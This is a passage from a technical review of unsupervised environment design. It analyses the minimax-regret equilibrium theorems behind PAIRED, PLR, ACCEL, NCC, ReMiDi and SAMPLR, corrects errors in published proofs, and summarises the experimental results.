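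Both bad equilibria above satisfy this theorem, because the two agents perform equally badly. Dennis and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a capable antagonist would lead the student to a minimax regret policy even without coordination. This is true if the antagonist plays optimally on every level, but equilibrium does not require it to play well on levels the adversary never chooses.

The weaker theorem is more useful as a test of equilibrium, because it implies that a run has not reached equilibrium if the student trails the antagonist. In Jiang and colleagues' maze experiments, PAIRED's antagonist earned higher training returns than the student. The generator's reward also oscillated mildly, falling as the student adapted and rising when the generator found new weaknesses. In car racing, the student trailed the antagonist for the whole run. PAIRED's main theorem therefore doesn't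 apply to the students from either set of experiments.

### A conflict between PAIRED's two theorems

The weaker theorem implies that the antagonist has no lead over the student at equilibrium. Under the joint condition, that lead equals the student's worst-case regret. Both results can hold only if the worst-case regret is zero, which requires a single policy that is optimal on every level. If some regret is irreducible, three separate players can never satisfy the main theorem's conditions when the student and antagonist have the same range of policies.

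Suppose the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor, the agent can't see which, and it has time to try only one end. A student that goes each way half the time has a regret of 0.5 on both levels, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. To keep the student's regret from falling below that, the opposing side has to alternate between two combinations: goal on the left with an antagonist that goes left, and goal on the right with an antagonist that goes right. The merged player in the proof can do this because it chooses the level and the antagonist's policy together. But in PAIRED, the antagonist sees no more than the student does, so it can't match its direction to the adversary's choice.

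PAIRED's regret estimate partly makes up for this. If an antagonist picks a direction at random on each of several attempts, its best return is usually 1, even though its average is 0.5. The estimate is then close to the true regret, but this is no longer the game in the theorem.

### The dual curriculum theorem

The PAIRED theorem doesn't cover plain PLR, because the student in plain PLR also learns from random levels. Jiang and colleagues analyse this case as a game within their dual curriculum framework. The curator supplies a share p of the training levels and the generator supplies the rest. The student maximises its average return over all these levels, and the curator and generator each have their own payoff.

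Their theorem concerns approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than some amount ε by switching strategy. Let B be the largest difference between the two adversaries' payoffs. If the three players are in equilibrium, one can treat the two adversaries as a single one that plays their mixture. The student and this combined adversary are then in an approximate equilibrium, and ε depends on the payoff assigned to the combined adversary:

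- 2B(1 − p) for the curator's payoff
- 2Bp for the generator's payoff
- 2Bp(1 − p) for the average of the two payoffs, weighted by p and 1 − p

In the corollary for PLR, the curator's payoff is the student's true regret. The generator's payoff is a constant, so choosing levels at random is as good for it as anything else. Let M be the student's worst-case regret, M* the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, and D the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. Then

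M ≤ M* + 2(1 − p)D

If p = 1, the last term disappears and the student has a minimax regret policy. This is the theoretical argument for robust PLR. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, plain PLR used a replay probability of 0.5. The last term then equals D, and since regret cannot exceed D, the bound holds for any policy. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* reports a replay probability of 0.95 for PLR in a domain with locked doors, which would make the last term a tenth of D.

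### Three errors in the published version

The paper contains three errors that could confuse a reader who checks this result, although none of them undermines the corollary.

- **The direction of the inequality.** The formula in the corollary puts the student's worst-case regret at or above M* − 2(1 − p)D. Every policy satisfies that, because no policy has a worst-case regret below M*. The accompanying words, which describe the student as close to the optimum, give the intended upper bound.
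- **The meaning of p.** In the theorem and its corollaries, p is the curator's share of training. In the paper's discussion of how to improve PLR, p is the probability of using a newly generated level, so the text recommends p = 0 where the corollary requires p = 1. The description of REPAIRED also uses this reversed meaning.
- **The use of B.** The theorem defines B by the difference between the adversaries' payoffs, but the proof also uses it to limit how much the student's return can differ between the curator's levels and the generator's. These quantities need not be related. Two adversaries with identical payoffs have B = 0, yet the student may earn different returns on their levels.

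The last error is harmless in the PLR corollary because D limits both quantities. The REPAIRED corollary relies only on the result for the weighted average payoff, and the proof of that result uses B correctly.

### A tighter bound

A more direct argument gives a better bound. At equilibrium, the student does as well as possible on its training levels, so its average regret there is no higher than a minimax regret policy's would be, which is at most M*. A share p of those levels comes from the curator, which picks levels where the student's regret is M. The student's average regret is therefore at least pM, so pM ≤ M* and

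M ≤ M*/p

If one policy is optimal on every level, M* and M are both 0 for any p above zero. Random levels then do no harm at equilibrium, because the student never has to do worse on one level to do better on another. The theoretical case for robust PLR therefore depends on irreducible regret. The partially observed mazes generally have irreducible regret, so the argument is relevant to them, but it would not apply to a domain where the student can see everything it needs.

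### A game where random levels do harm

Jiang and colleagues construct a game to show that random training levels can raise worst-case regret at equilibrium. The version below has 100 levels and p = 0.5. The curator picks levels 1 and 2 equally often, and the generator chooses uniformly from all 100. The last column is calculated from the others.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Each of levels 3–100 | Average return in training |
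|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.255 |
| Policy B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.255 |
| Policy C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.300 |
| Policy D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.300 |

The minimax regret policy mixes A and B equally. It earns 0.5 on each of levels 1 and 2, where the best possible return is 1, so its regret there is 0.5. On the other levels its regret is 0.3. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, because a policy's expected returns on levels 1 and 2 can't add up to more than 1.

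The student in this game earns more from C and D. If it mixes them equally, it earns 0.3 on every level. Its regret is 0.7 on levels 1 and 2 and zero on the others, so the curator has no better choice than those two levels. The student can't gain by switching to A or B, which earn 0.255 on average. The players are in equilibrium, but the student's worst-case regret is 0.7 instead of 0.5.

C and D sacrifice performance on the two levels where the most is at stake to do well on the ordinary levels, which make up nearly half of training. With these payoffs, the game needs more than ten levels, because with fewer than ten the generator would pick levels 1 and 2 so often that A and B would earn more than C and D.

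In all the games considered here, the return range is 1 and the minimum worst-case regret is 0.5. For p = 0.5, the published bound allows the student's worst-case regret to exceed that minimum by 1.0, reaching 1.5, even though regret can't exceed 1. The bounds become more informative as p rises. The table compares them with the most harm that games of this kind can approach when they have many levels and adjusted payoffs.

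| Curator's share, p | Excess allowed by the published bound | Excess allowed by the tighter bound | Excess these games can approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues claim that their bound is within a constant factor of the worst case. The factor in the table is about four, which is consistent with their claim. At p = 0.9, the tighter bound can be improved by almost nothing.

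### REPAIRED and ACCEL

In the corollary for REPAIRED, both adversaries maximise the student's true regret. Any mixture of their levels also maximises it, so the three-player equilibrium is an exact equilibrium between the student and a single regret-maximising adversary. The student then has a minimax regret policy for any value of p.

In the code, the two adversaries have different payoffs because they use different approximations of regret. The generator affects the student only through the levels it supplies to the buffer, so the real game is closer to the one for robust PLR.

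*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* gives no separate proof for ACCEL. It remarks in one sentence that the student follows a minimax regret strategy if ACCEL reaches a Nash equilibrium, citing the PLR corollary as the reason. The corollary applies to ACCEL because editing changes where new levels come from, not what the student learns from.

The minimax regret guarantee carries over to ACCEL only at a full equilibrium, where no level in Θ has higher regret than the ones the curator is replaying. Even if none of the edited or new levels that ACCEL tests has higher regret than the stored ones, a level with much higher regret could exist many edits away. The student's policy would then be minimax regret at best over the levels the search can reach.

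The paper's assumption that regret varies smoothly with the level doesn't guarantee that small edits will find the level with the highest regret, because a smooth function can have several peaks. If all the stored levels are near a lower peak, small edits will lead back to it and may never reach the higher one.

### Does a minimax regret policy always succeed?

The main practical promise of these theorems is that the student will succeed wherever success is possible. The success theorem of Dennis and colleagues guarantees this only under the conditions given earlier, so *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* is wrong to treat such success as another way of describing a minimax regret strategy.

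The five-level game meets these conditions. Successes earn between 75 and 100 and failures between −1 and 0, so rewards vary by at most 25 within a class and the gap between the classes is 75. The table adds a new student that ignores the safe 75-point policy and picks one of the other five policies at random before every episode.

| Student | Expected return on each level | Worst regret | Failures |
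|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays the 75-point policy | 75 | 25 | None |
| Always plays one of the other five | 100 on four levels, 0 on one | 100 | Every episode on one level |
| Picks one of the other five at random | 80 | 20 | A fifth of episodes on every level |

If the student must choose a fixed policy, the minimax regret policy is the one that always succeeds, as the theorem guarantees. If the student can randomise, the uniform mixture has a lower worst-case regret, even though it fails a fifth of the time on levels the student could always have solved. No strategy has a worst-case regret below 20, because none averages more than 80 over the five levels, and only the uniform mixture achieves 20.

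The proof is invalid because it assumes that failing a solvable level reduces expected return by at least the whole gap. A policy that fails a fifth of the time incurs only a fifth of that loss, and its higher return in the other episodes can more than make up for it.

Forbidding randomisation wouldn't help, because the game would then have no equilibrium. The 75-point policy is never a best response, since some other policy earns at least 80 on average under any distribution of levels. If the student plays one of the other policies, the adversary chooses the level where it fails, and the student then does better by switching. The minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium only because the student can randomise. An ideal run of robust PLR on this game would therefore end with a student that fails one episode in five.

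A weaker guarantee survives on levels without chance events. The policy that always succeeds has a worst-case regret no larger than the larger of the two spreads, so the same is true of any minimax regret policy. Failing a solvable level with probability q costs at least q times the gap. Therefore

q ≤ larger spread / gap

In the five-level game, this allows a failure rate of up to 25/75, or one in three, and the actual rate is one in five. If every success earns one fixed reward and every failure earns another, both spreads and the failure rate are 0.

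Discounting can make this guarantee inapplicable. Dennis and colleagues trained their maze agents with a discount factor of 0.995, so a reward of 1 that arrives after 250 steps is worth about 0.29 at the start of the episode, while an immediate reward is worth nearly 1. Even if every success earned the same reward, the discounted returns for success would have a spread of about 0.71, which exceeds the gap of about 0.29 between the slowest success and failure.

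### Players that are only nearly optimal

The theorems assume that every player is doing as well as it possibly can. The reasoning behind the tighter bound also works for players that fall short. Suppose that

- the student's average return on its training levels is within δ of the best any policy could get there,
- a share p of those levels are ones the adversary has chosen as the hardest, and
- the student's true regret on the chosen levels is within η of its worst-case regret.

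The student's average regret on its training levels is at most M* + δ. The chosen levels alone contribute at least p(M − η) to that average. Rearranging gives

M ≤ (M* + δ)/p + η

This inequality explains why selecting levels by regret helps an imperfect student. In the earlier mouse-and-cheese example, always running to the corner lowered average return by at most 0.001. If one policy is optimal on every level, then M* = 0, and with δ = p = 0.001 the inequality allows a worst-case regret of 1. If the adversary always chose the worst level, p would be 1, and the same δ would limit worst-case regret to 0.001.

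With δ = 0, domain randomisation would be enough in this example, because a student that did as well as possible on average over a distribution that included every level would have no regret on any of them. The equilibrium theorems assume a perfect student, so they leave out one of the best reasons for having an adversary.

Robust PLR doesn't have p = 1 in this sense, even though its student learns only from replays. Under the maze settings described earlier, the top-ranked level gets about 61% of replays. If that level is the one where the student's regret is highest, the student's worst-case regret is at most about 1.6 times M* + δ. Some imprecision in the curator's choice of levels is therefore tolerable.

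Errors in η can be far more damaging, because η adds directly to the bound and can be as large as the whole return range. It can get that large when the student always fails some solvable level and the level's usual scores are zero, or when the random generator never produces the level. The student may then train almost perfectly on every level in the buffer and still have the highest possible regret elsewhere.

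Buffer size can also matter. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* varied the number of stored levels in two grid-world domains. The size made little difference in the domain where the student crosses four rooms, but smaller buffers led to worse test results in the domain with locked doors. There, the smallest buffer, with 500 levels, was the only one that failed to beat uniform sampling from the full set of levels. These experiments measured average test returns, so they don't show how much worst-case regret changed.

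### The assumptions beside the code

| Player | What the theorems assume | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | It can choose any level in Θ | PAIRED can use only the levels its generator has learned to build. PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL replay levels from a finite buffer, which held 4,000 in Jiang and colleagues' mazes. |
| Adversary | It maximises true regret | PAIRED uses the antagonist's best return minus the student's mean return, with negative values set to zero. The replay methods use biased scores based on the student's own returns and predictions. |
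| Adversary | It chooses only the student's worst levels | PLR's replay formula favours high-ranking levels but also gives some weight to every other stored level, partly according to how long ago the student played it. |
| Adversary | It responds fully to the current student | PAIRED's generator changes by small gradient steps. A stored level keeps its old score until the student plays it again. |
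| Adversary and antagonist | They best-respond jointly | They are separate networks, and each learns with its own PPO updates. |
| Student | It learns only from levels chosen for high regret | This holds for PAIRED, robust PLR, REPAIRED and ACCEL, as far as their estimates are accurate. Plain PLR also trains on random levels. |
| Student | It does as well as possible on the current levels | It takes gradient steps on limited batches. In PAIRED's mazes, 30 parallel environments collected the episodes for each update. |
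| Student | It can use any policy, including random mixtures | It is one network of fixed size, with a 256-unit memory layer in PAIRED's mazes. It samples its actions at random, but those experiments gave it no entropy bonus to keep them varied. |
| All players | They are already in equilibrium | Training stops after a set number of steps, such as 250 million in Jiang and colleagues' main maze comparison. |

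## Whether training reaches an equilibrium, and how good an equilibrium policy is

The equilibrium theorems apply only once the players are in equilibrium, and Mead and colleagues, like earlier UED researchers, make their guarantee conditional on reaching one. One idealised algorithm provably converges, but to a weaker kind of solution than the theorems need. Even at equilibrium, if some levels have irreducible regret, a student can have the lowest possible worst-case regret and still do badly on most other levels.

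### Why simultaneous learning can circle

The corridor from the previous section, where the student can try only one end and can't see which one holds the goal, makes a game small enough to follow by hand. Let x be the probability that the student goes left and y the probability that the adversary puts the goal on the left. The student's expected regret is the probability that the two sides differ:

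x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y

At the equilibrium, both probabilities are 0.5 and so is the expected regret.

In gradient play, both players adjust their probabilities at the same time, each in the direction that improves its own payoff. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

new x = x + 0.1 × (2y − 1)

new y = y − 0.1 × (2x − 1)

The table follows a student that starts with a slight preference for the left.

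| Updates | Student goes left | Goal is on the left | Student's worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

When the student prefers the left, the adversary does better by moving the goal to the right. The student follows, and then the adversary does better by moving the goal back to the left. The student passes through the minimax regret policy around updates 8 and 24, but it doesn't stay there because the adversary favours one side at those moments. Each update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1.02, so the policies spiral outward until their probabilities reach 0 or 1. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it.

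Over the first lap, though, both probabilities average within 0.02 of 0.5. This is an instance of a general result that if each player's average payoff approaches that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, the players' time-averaged strategies approach an equilibrium. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this result to motivate an adversary that reweights groups of training prompts. The result requires a convex–concave game, which roughly means that neither player can get stuck at a point where no small change helps but a larger one would. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and the paper treats the result only as a guiding principle for deep reinforcement learning.

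An average policy is also awkward to use, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. A designer would have to store many versions of the student and pick one at random for each episode. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) warns that a mixture can be good even if none of its policies is. In its example, a mixture satisfies the constraints on average but breaks them every time, because it alternates between going too far left and too far right.

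Other theorists try to bring the players' current strategies to equilibrium, which is called last-iterate convergence. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that, when the players learn independently from their own payoffs, this is strictly harder than bringing their average strategies to equilibrium. It also gives a procedure that converts one kind of convergence into the other, but with a slower rate. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) achieves the rate in its title, where T is the number of rounds, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. These guarantees also rely on payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, as in the corridor game, but a neural network's return is not linear in its weights.

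### A convergence proof for an idealised algorithm

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) obtained what they describe as the first convergence guarantees for UED in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. They point out that PAIRED's theory treats training as a game with a finite table of payoffs, whereas PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks on both sides. Optimisation theory provides few guarantees for such games.

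Their method, NCC (for nonconvex–concave), makes the adversary much simpler. It has a fixed set of N levels, and its strategy is a list y of N probabilities. If x stands for the student's weights and sᵢ(x) for its score on level i, such as its regret, the objective is

min over x of max over y of [ y₁s₁(x) + … + y_N s_N(x) + α × entropy of y ]

This is the same objective as ADD's, with α in place of 1/ω. The entropy term makes the adversary's side strongly concave, so there is exactly one best distribution for any given student, and gradient steps lead towards it. One iteration goes as follows:

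1. The program draws training levels according to y.
2. It scores the student on every level in the set.
3. The student takes one small gradient step to raise its return on the drawn levels.
4. The adversary takes a much larger step towards high-scoring levels and more entropy, and the program adjusts the result so that it is again a valid list of probabilities.

The difference in step size lets the adversary nearly keep up with the student. In the corridor game, the entropy term is enough to reverse the drift. With both step sizes at 0.1 and α = 0.2, the players spiral inwards by about 2% per update instead of outwards. Near the equilibrium and with small steps, this happens whenever α is larger than the student's step size.

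The proof needs several assumptions:

- The number of levels and the length of an episode are finite, and states and rewards are bounded.
- The student gives every action at least some minimum probability.
- The student's action probabilities change smoothly, and at a limited rate, as its weights change. Bounded weights and smooth activation functions are enough to ensure this.
- The adversary gives every level at least some minimum probability ξ.
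- The score is either regret or the negative of the return, and its estimates are unbiased. For regret, this requires an oracle.

Under these assumptions, Monette and colleagues use a general theorem by Tianyi Lin and colleagues to show that NCC finds an ε-stationary policy, where the slope of the student's objective is smaller than ε when the adversary plays its best response. The policy and that response form an approximate first-order Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain much by taking small gradient steps.

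Approximate stationarity is considerably weaker than the Nash equilibrium in the earlier theorems. Suppose a level has two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, and the student picks the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = −7, p is about 0.001 and regret is 0.999. The slope, p(1 − p), is also about 0.001, so the policy counts as 0.01-stationary even though it nearly always fails. A minimum action probability raises p a little but doesn't remove the flat region. Real students can be in the same position on a hard maze they almost never solve. The bound on worst-case regret for imperfect players requires the student's average return to be close to the best possible, which stationarity doesn't guarantee.

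The guarantee also applies to the best policy found during the run, not the final one. Monette and colleagues leave last-iterate convergence to future work. Because the objective includes an entropy term, even its global optimum could have a worst-case regret 0.27 above the minimum, by the calculation given earlier for ADD. This assumes 4,000 levels and α = 0.032, the values used for regret in mazes. The worst case is taken only over levels in the set.

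The theorem is also impractical to follow directly, because its step size for the student is very small. The step size falls with the cube of a constant that is at least 4,000α when there are 4,000 levels. For α = 0.032, the step size is at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, up to a constant factor. The maze experiments used 0.001, although with a different optimiser.

### How the tested version differs from the proven one

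Monette and colleagues say openly that the choices their theory requires led to worse results, and they changed most of them for the experiments.

| | Version in the theorem | Version in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | A fixed set | A buffer that takes in high-scoring new levels, except in Craftax |
| Student's update | One plain policy-gradient step | PPO, with several steps per batch in some domains |
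| Optimiser | Ordinary stochastic gradient descent | An adaptive optimiser |
| Score | Regret or negative return | Also positive value loss (PVL) and learnability |
| Entropy weight α | Constant and above zero | Zero in XLand-Minigrid, and shrinking over time in Craftax |

Setting α to zero removes the strong concavity the proof depends on. Learnability breaks another assumption, because a student that raises its return doesn't necessarily lower the adversary's payoff.

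The team tested NCC in mazes, in XLand-Minigrid and in Craftax, a survival game on a grid, with 10 training runs per method. In the mazes, the only one of the three with a regret oracle, NCC with true regret had by far the highest solve rates on the hardest solvable levels. This fits the JaxNav result that regret works well as a score when the program can calculate it accurately.

In XLand-Minigrid, NCC beat earlier methods only when it used learnability. In Craftax it did about as well as SFL, which the researchers attribute to both methods using the same generalised learnability score. The two domains where regret cannot be computed therefore provide little evidence that the regret game itself produced the gains. Scoring the whole buffer also takes time. NCC with learnability ran for 3 hours 32 minutes in XLand-Minigrid, compared with 2 hours 48 minutes for PLR, and for 5 hours 35 minutes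 in Craftax, compared with 3 hours 25 minutes.

### Stagnation when regret is irreducible

Even an algorithm that reliably reached a Nash equilibrium might leave the student poorly trained. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem regret stagnation. Its main example mixes ordinary mazes with T-mazes, in which the student must turn left or right towards a goal it can't see. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. A student that guesses earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1, and no policy can reduce the worst case below that. Regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9. A regret-maximising adversary therefore eventually chooses only T-mazes, where the student has nothing left to learn, and it may never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

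In a smaller game from the same paper, we can calculate how much the student loses. The student sees one of three pictures and chooses A or B. Each picture belongs to two levels, which the student can't tell apart. The last two columns follow from the rewards.

| Level | Picture | Reward for A | Reward for B | Regret of a student that guesses | Lowest worst-case regret for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
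| θ₁ | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| θ₂ | 1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| θ₃ | 2 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| θ₄ | 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| θ₅ | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| θ₆ | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

On picture 3, the student can do no better than guess, so the minimax regret over the whole game is 1. Once the student guesses there, the adversary chooses θ₅ and θ₆ equally often and cannot increase regret by choosing other levels. If the student also guesses on pictures 1 and 2, as an untrained network might, its regret on θ₂ and θ₃ is 0.7. The players are then in equilibrium and the student has a minimax regret policy, but choosing A with probability 0.875 on picture 1 would reduce the worst regret there from 0.7 to 0.175. The student never sees picture 1 in training, so it never learns to do this. When Beukman and colleagues ran this game, an adversary with access to exact regret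 quickly stopped choosing the first four levels.

An entropy term only partly solves the problem. With α = 0.032, the adversary's best distribution still includes every level, so at an exact equilibrium the student would play almost as well as possible on all three pictures. But while the student is guessing, θ₂ comes up in only about one episode in 24,000, and it becomes rarer as the student improves. Scoring levels by learnability doesn't avoid the problem either, because a T-maze where the student guesses scores as highly as the earlier coin-flip level.

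### Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret

Minimax regret treats all policies with the same worst case as equally good. Beukman and colleagues add a way of choosing among them, called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. Its definition uses a sequence of games:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game. Record the levels that the adversary uses and every sequence of observations and actions that the student can experience on them.
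2. Fix the student's behaviour after all the recorded sequences. Remove the levels already used from the adversary's options.
3. Find an equilibrium of the remaining game, in which the student can change only the rest of its behaviour. Add the new levels and sequences to the record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the adversary has used every level. The final policy is Bayesian level-perfect.

In the picture game, step 1 fixes the guess on picture 3. The adversary must then choose among θ₁ to θ₄, and the student reaches the 0.175 that is possible on each pair.

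Beukman and colleagues prove that every round keeps the overall minimax regret guarantee, leaves regret on the recorded levels unchanged, and never raises the worst regret over the remaining levels. That worst regret may not fall as far as it could, because some remaining levels can begin exactly like recorded ones, and the student must then start with the behaviour that suited the recorded levels.

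A more obvious refinement would require minimax regret from every point in an episode onwards, but it fails in a betting example from the same paper. The student sees a signal that is right 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which of two levels it is in. If it always bets on the signal, it wins $98 on average on either level, and its regret is $2. If it recalculates minimax regret after seeing the signal, both levels are still possible and the calculation doesn't depend on their probabilities, so it bets on each with probability one half and its regret rises to $100. Fixing earlier behaviour and changing only what happens elsewhere avoids this inconsistency.

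### ReMiDi

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is the algorithm that follows this definition. In its ideal form, it trains a separate policy and adversary to equilibrium in each round and combines the policies. The version that Beukman and colleagues tested builds on robust PLR and simplifies the procedure:

1. The program runs robust PLR with one level buffer for a fixed number of iterations, 1,000 in the mazes, and assumes that the players are then close to equilibrium.
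2. It starts a new buffer. For each candidate level, it repeats the student's actions on the levels in the earlier buffers and compares the observations.
3. If the whole episode looks the same as on an earlier level, the program rejects the candidate. Otherwise the level can enter the buffer if its regret is high enough.
4. The student trains on the new buffer, but it learns only from the parts of an episode that it can distinguish from the earlier levels.
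5. After another 1,000 iterations, the program starts the next buffer. When it reaches the last one, it stays there.

The maze experiments used four buffers of 256 levels each, and the other domains used two. A single network plays all the rounds, so later training can still change what it learned earlier. The researchers chose not to retrain it on the old buffers.

The experiments compared ReMiDi with robust PLR in domains built to contain irreducible regret, using 10 training runs per method and exact or near-exact regret scores. When half of the random levels were T-mazes, robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and solved few of the ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi solved many more. In another test, the student could see nothing in half of the mazes. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on these blind mazes but could still solve many ordinary ones, so ReMiDi's advantage was smaller.

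Robust PLR and ReMiDi differ most clearly in a game with 64 levers. On some levels the student can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. On the others the correct lever is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing on a hidden level gives an average regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level is never more than 2. Students trained with either method chose the correct lever on hidden levels about one time in 64, which is the best possible. On visible levels, ReMiDi's students always chose correctly, while robust PLR's failed.

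In some levels of the robotics test, a simulated robot had to walk. In the others, it gained or lost 10,000 points depending on the direction of a single action, and it couldn't observe which direction was correct. The table shows the average return on undisturbed walking after training.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
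| Return-minimising adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

These are large effects, but the designers made the useless levels as tempting as possible. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that irreducible regret hasn't been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that the usual scores measure regret badly, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. But the usual scores don't reliably prevent stagnation, because they are sometimes accurate when regret is irreducible. For a student that guesses in a T-maze and correctly predicts an average return of 0, the MaxMC score equals the true regret of 1.

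The full procedure could need as many rounds as there are levels, and each round requires its own equilibrium, which training may not reach. The designer must also decide when to change buffers. The hardest requirement is knowing whether an earlier level could have produced the same observations. The program could check this exactly because the test domains were deterministic. In domains with chance events, it would need a learned model of which observations are likely.

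### Students that lose the ability to learn

A student can also stop improving on high-scoring levels because its network has deteriorated. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Kinetix, a collection of randomly generated physics tasks, over runs of 2 billion steps. On the most complex tasks, PLR's students had fast-growing network weights, and their value predictions became worse at ranking outcomes. PVL stayed high on the replayed levels although the students rarely solved them.

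That pattern resembles regret stagnation, but the researchers addressed it differently, leaving the rules for choosing levels unchanged. They capped the size of the weights and trained the value function to predict a probability for each range of returns instead of a single number. With these changes, students did better under PLR, ACCEL and SFL, and PVL fell under PLR. In longer runs on the simplest tasks, ordinary PLR students lost return between 2 and 5 billion steps, while those trained with the changes kept improving.

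At least some of the regret remaining on those levels was therefore reducible. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have measured irreducible regret. Their remedy also helped under domain randomisation, so the damage can occur without an adaptive curriculum. Their results make it risky to infer from a stalled run that the student has reached equilibrium.

### When the curriculum distorts beliefs

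A regret-seeking adversary can also mislead the student about how common hidden conditions are. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a car on roads that occasionally have invisible ice. If ice is far more common in the curriculum than in reality, the student learns to drive slowly in all weather, which is the best policy for the training levels but not for real roads.

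In one test of this, the student crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Each level has one correct fruit, which the student can't see. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns 0. In reality, the apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing the banana is better, averaging 3.0 against 2.1 for the apple. If the curriculum shows apple levels 80% of the time, the apple averages 2.4 in training and the banana 2.0, so the student learns to choose the apple.

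Even if training works perfectly, maximizing average return in this game also conflicts with minimizing maximum regret. A student that reaches the last room and chooses the banana with probability b has a regret of 3b on apple levels and 10(1 − b) on banana levels.

| Policy | Average return at the real frequencies | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always the banana | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| The banana with probability 10/13 | 2.79 | 2.31 |

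The minimax regret policy, shown in the second row, gives up about 0.21 points on average to protect against an adversary that could choose the correct fruit. That protection makes sense if nobody knows how often each fruit is correct, but a designer who knows the 70% figure is not completely ignorant. Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret keeps the same policy because its beliefs are based on the adversary's distribution, not on how often each fruit is actually correct.

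The simplest correction is to draw the hidden fact at its real frequency and let the curriculum choose everything else, such as the number of rooms. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. In the fruit task, it worked better than the alternatives. Domain randomisation used the right frequencies but levelled off at an average return of about 1.0, because crossing many rooms is hard without a curriculum. Robust PLR did worst, because its curriculum kept changing which fruit was more common.

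Naive grounding has a cost on icy roads, where the student needs plenty of practice on ice even if ice is rare. SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the student learns from them. At each step of a replayed episode:

1. The student observes the real training level and chooses an action.
2. The program calculates how likely the hidden facts are, given everything the student has observed so far and their real frequencies.
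3. It draws a fictitious state from those probabilities, such as the same car position with the ice in different places.
4. It applies the student's action in the fictitious state, and the student learns from the resulting reward and next state.

The curriculum thus determines which situations the student practises in, while the student learns what to expect there from the real frequencies. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting policy is close to optimal given those expectations on every level, including rare ones. They measure the student's shortfall against the best policy that has correct beliefs about the hidden facts. Ordinary regret is measured against a policy that can know those facts, so SAMPLR pursues a different objective wherever they matter.

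For the driving test, the probability of black ice on each piece of track averaged about 6% in training. The table shows average returns on the Formula One tracks over 10 training runs.

| Chance of ice per piece of track | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
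| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding at the real frequencies and much better at 40% and 60% ice. Robust PLR did worst in every row. Its curriculum showed students less ice than domain randomisation did, probably because clear tracks allow higher returns and so larger regret scores. The direction of this distortion depends on the rewards, and a designer could easily guess it wrong.

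SAMPLR needs the real frequencies of the hidden facts and a simulator that can be reset to any state. In the driving test, a second simulator provided perfect fictitious states, so the results don't reflect the errors a learned model would make. The method also assumes that the curriculum includes every level that can occur in reality. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximising adversary may violate this assumption by choosing only levels with irreducible regret. SAMPLR couldn't compensate for the missing levels, because it only corrects what the student learns from levels it plays.

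## Experiments on transfer to unseen levels

Nobody can measure a trained student's worst-case regret over every level of a large domain. Most UED papers instead report zero-shot transfer, the student's performance on new levels without further training. PAIRED beat domain randomisation in the first of these experiments but lost to it a year later. Replay methods then performed best, but in the newest comparisons the best method varies by domain.

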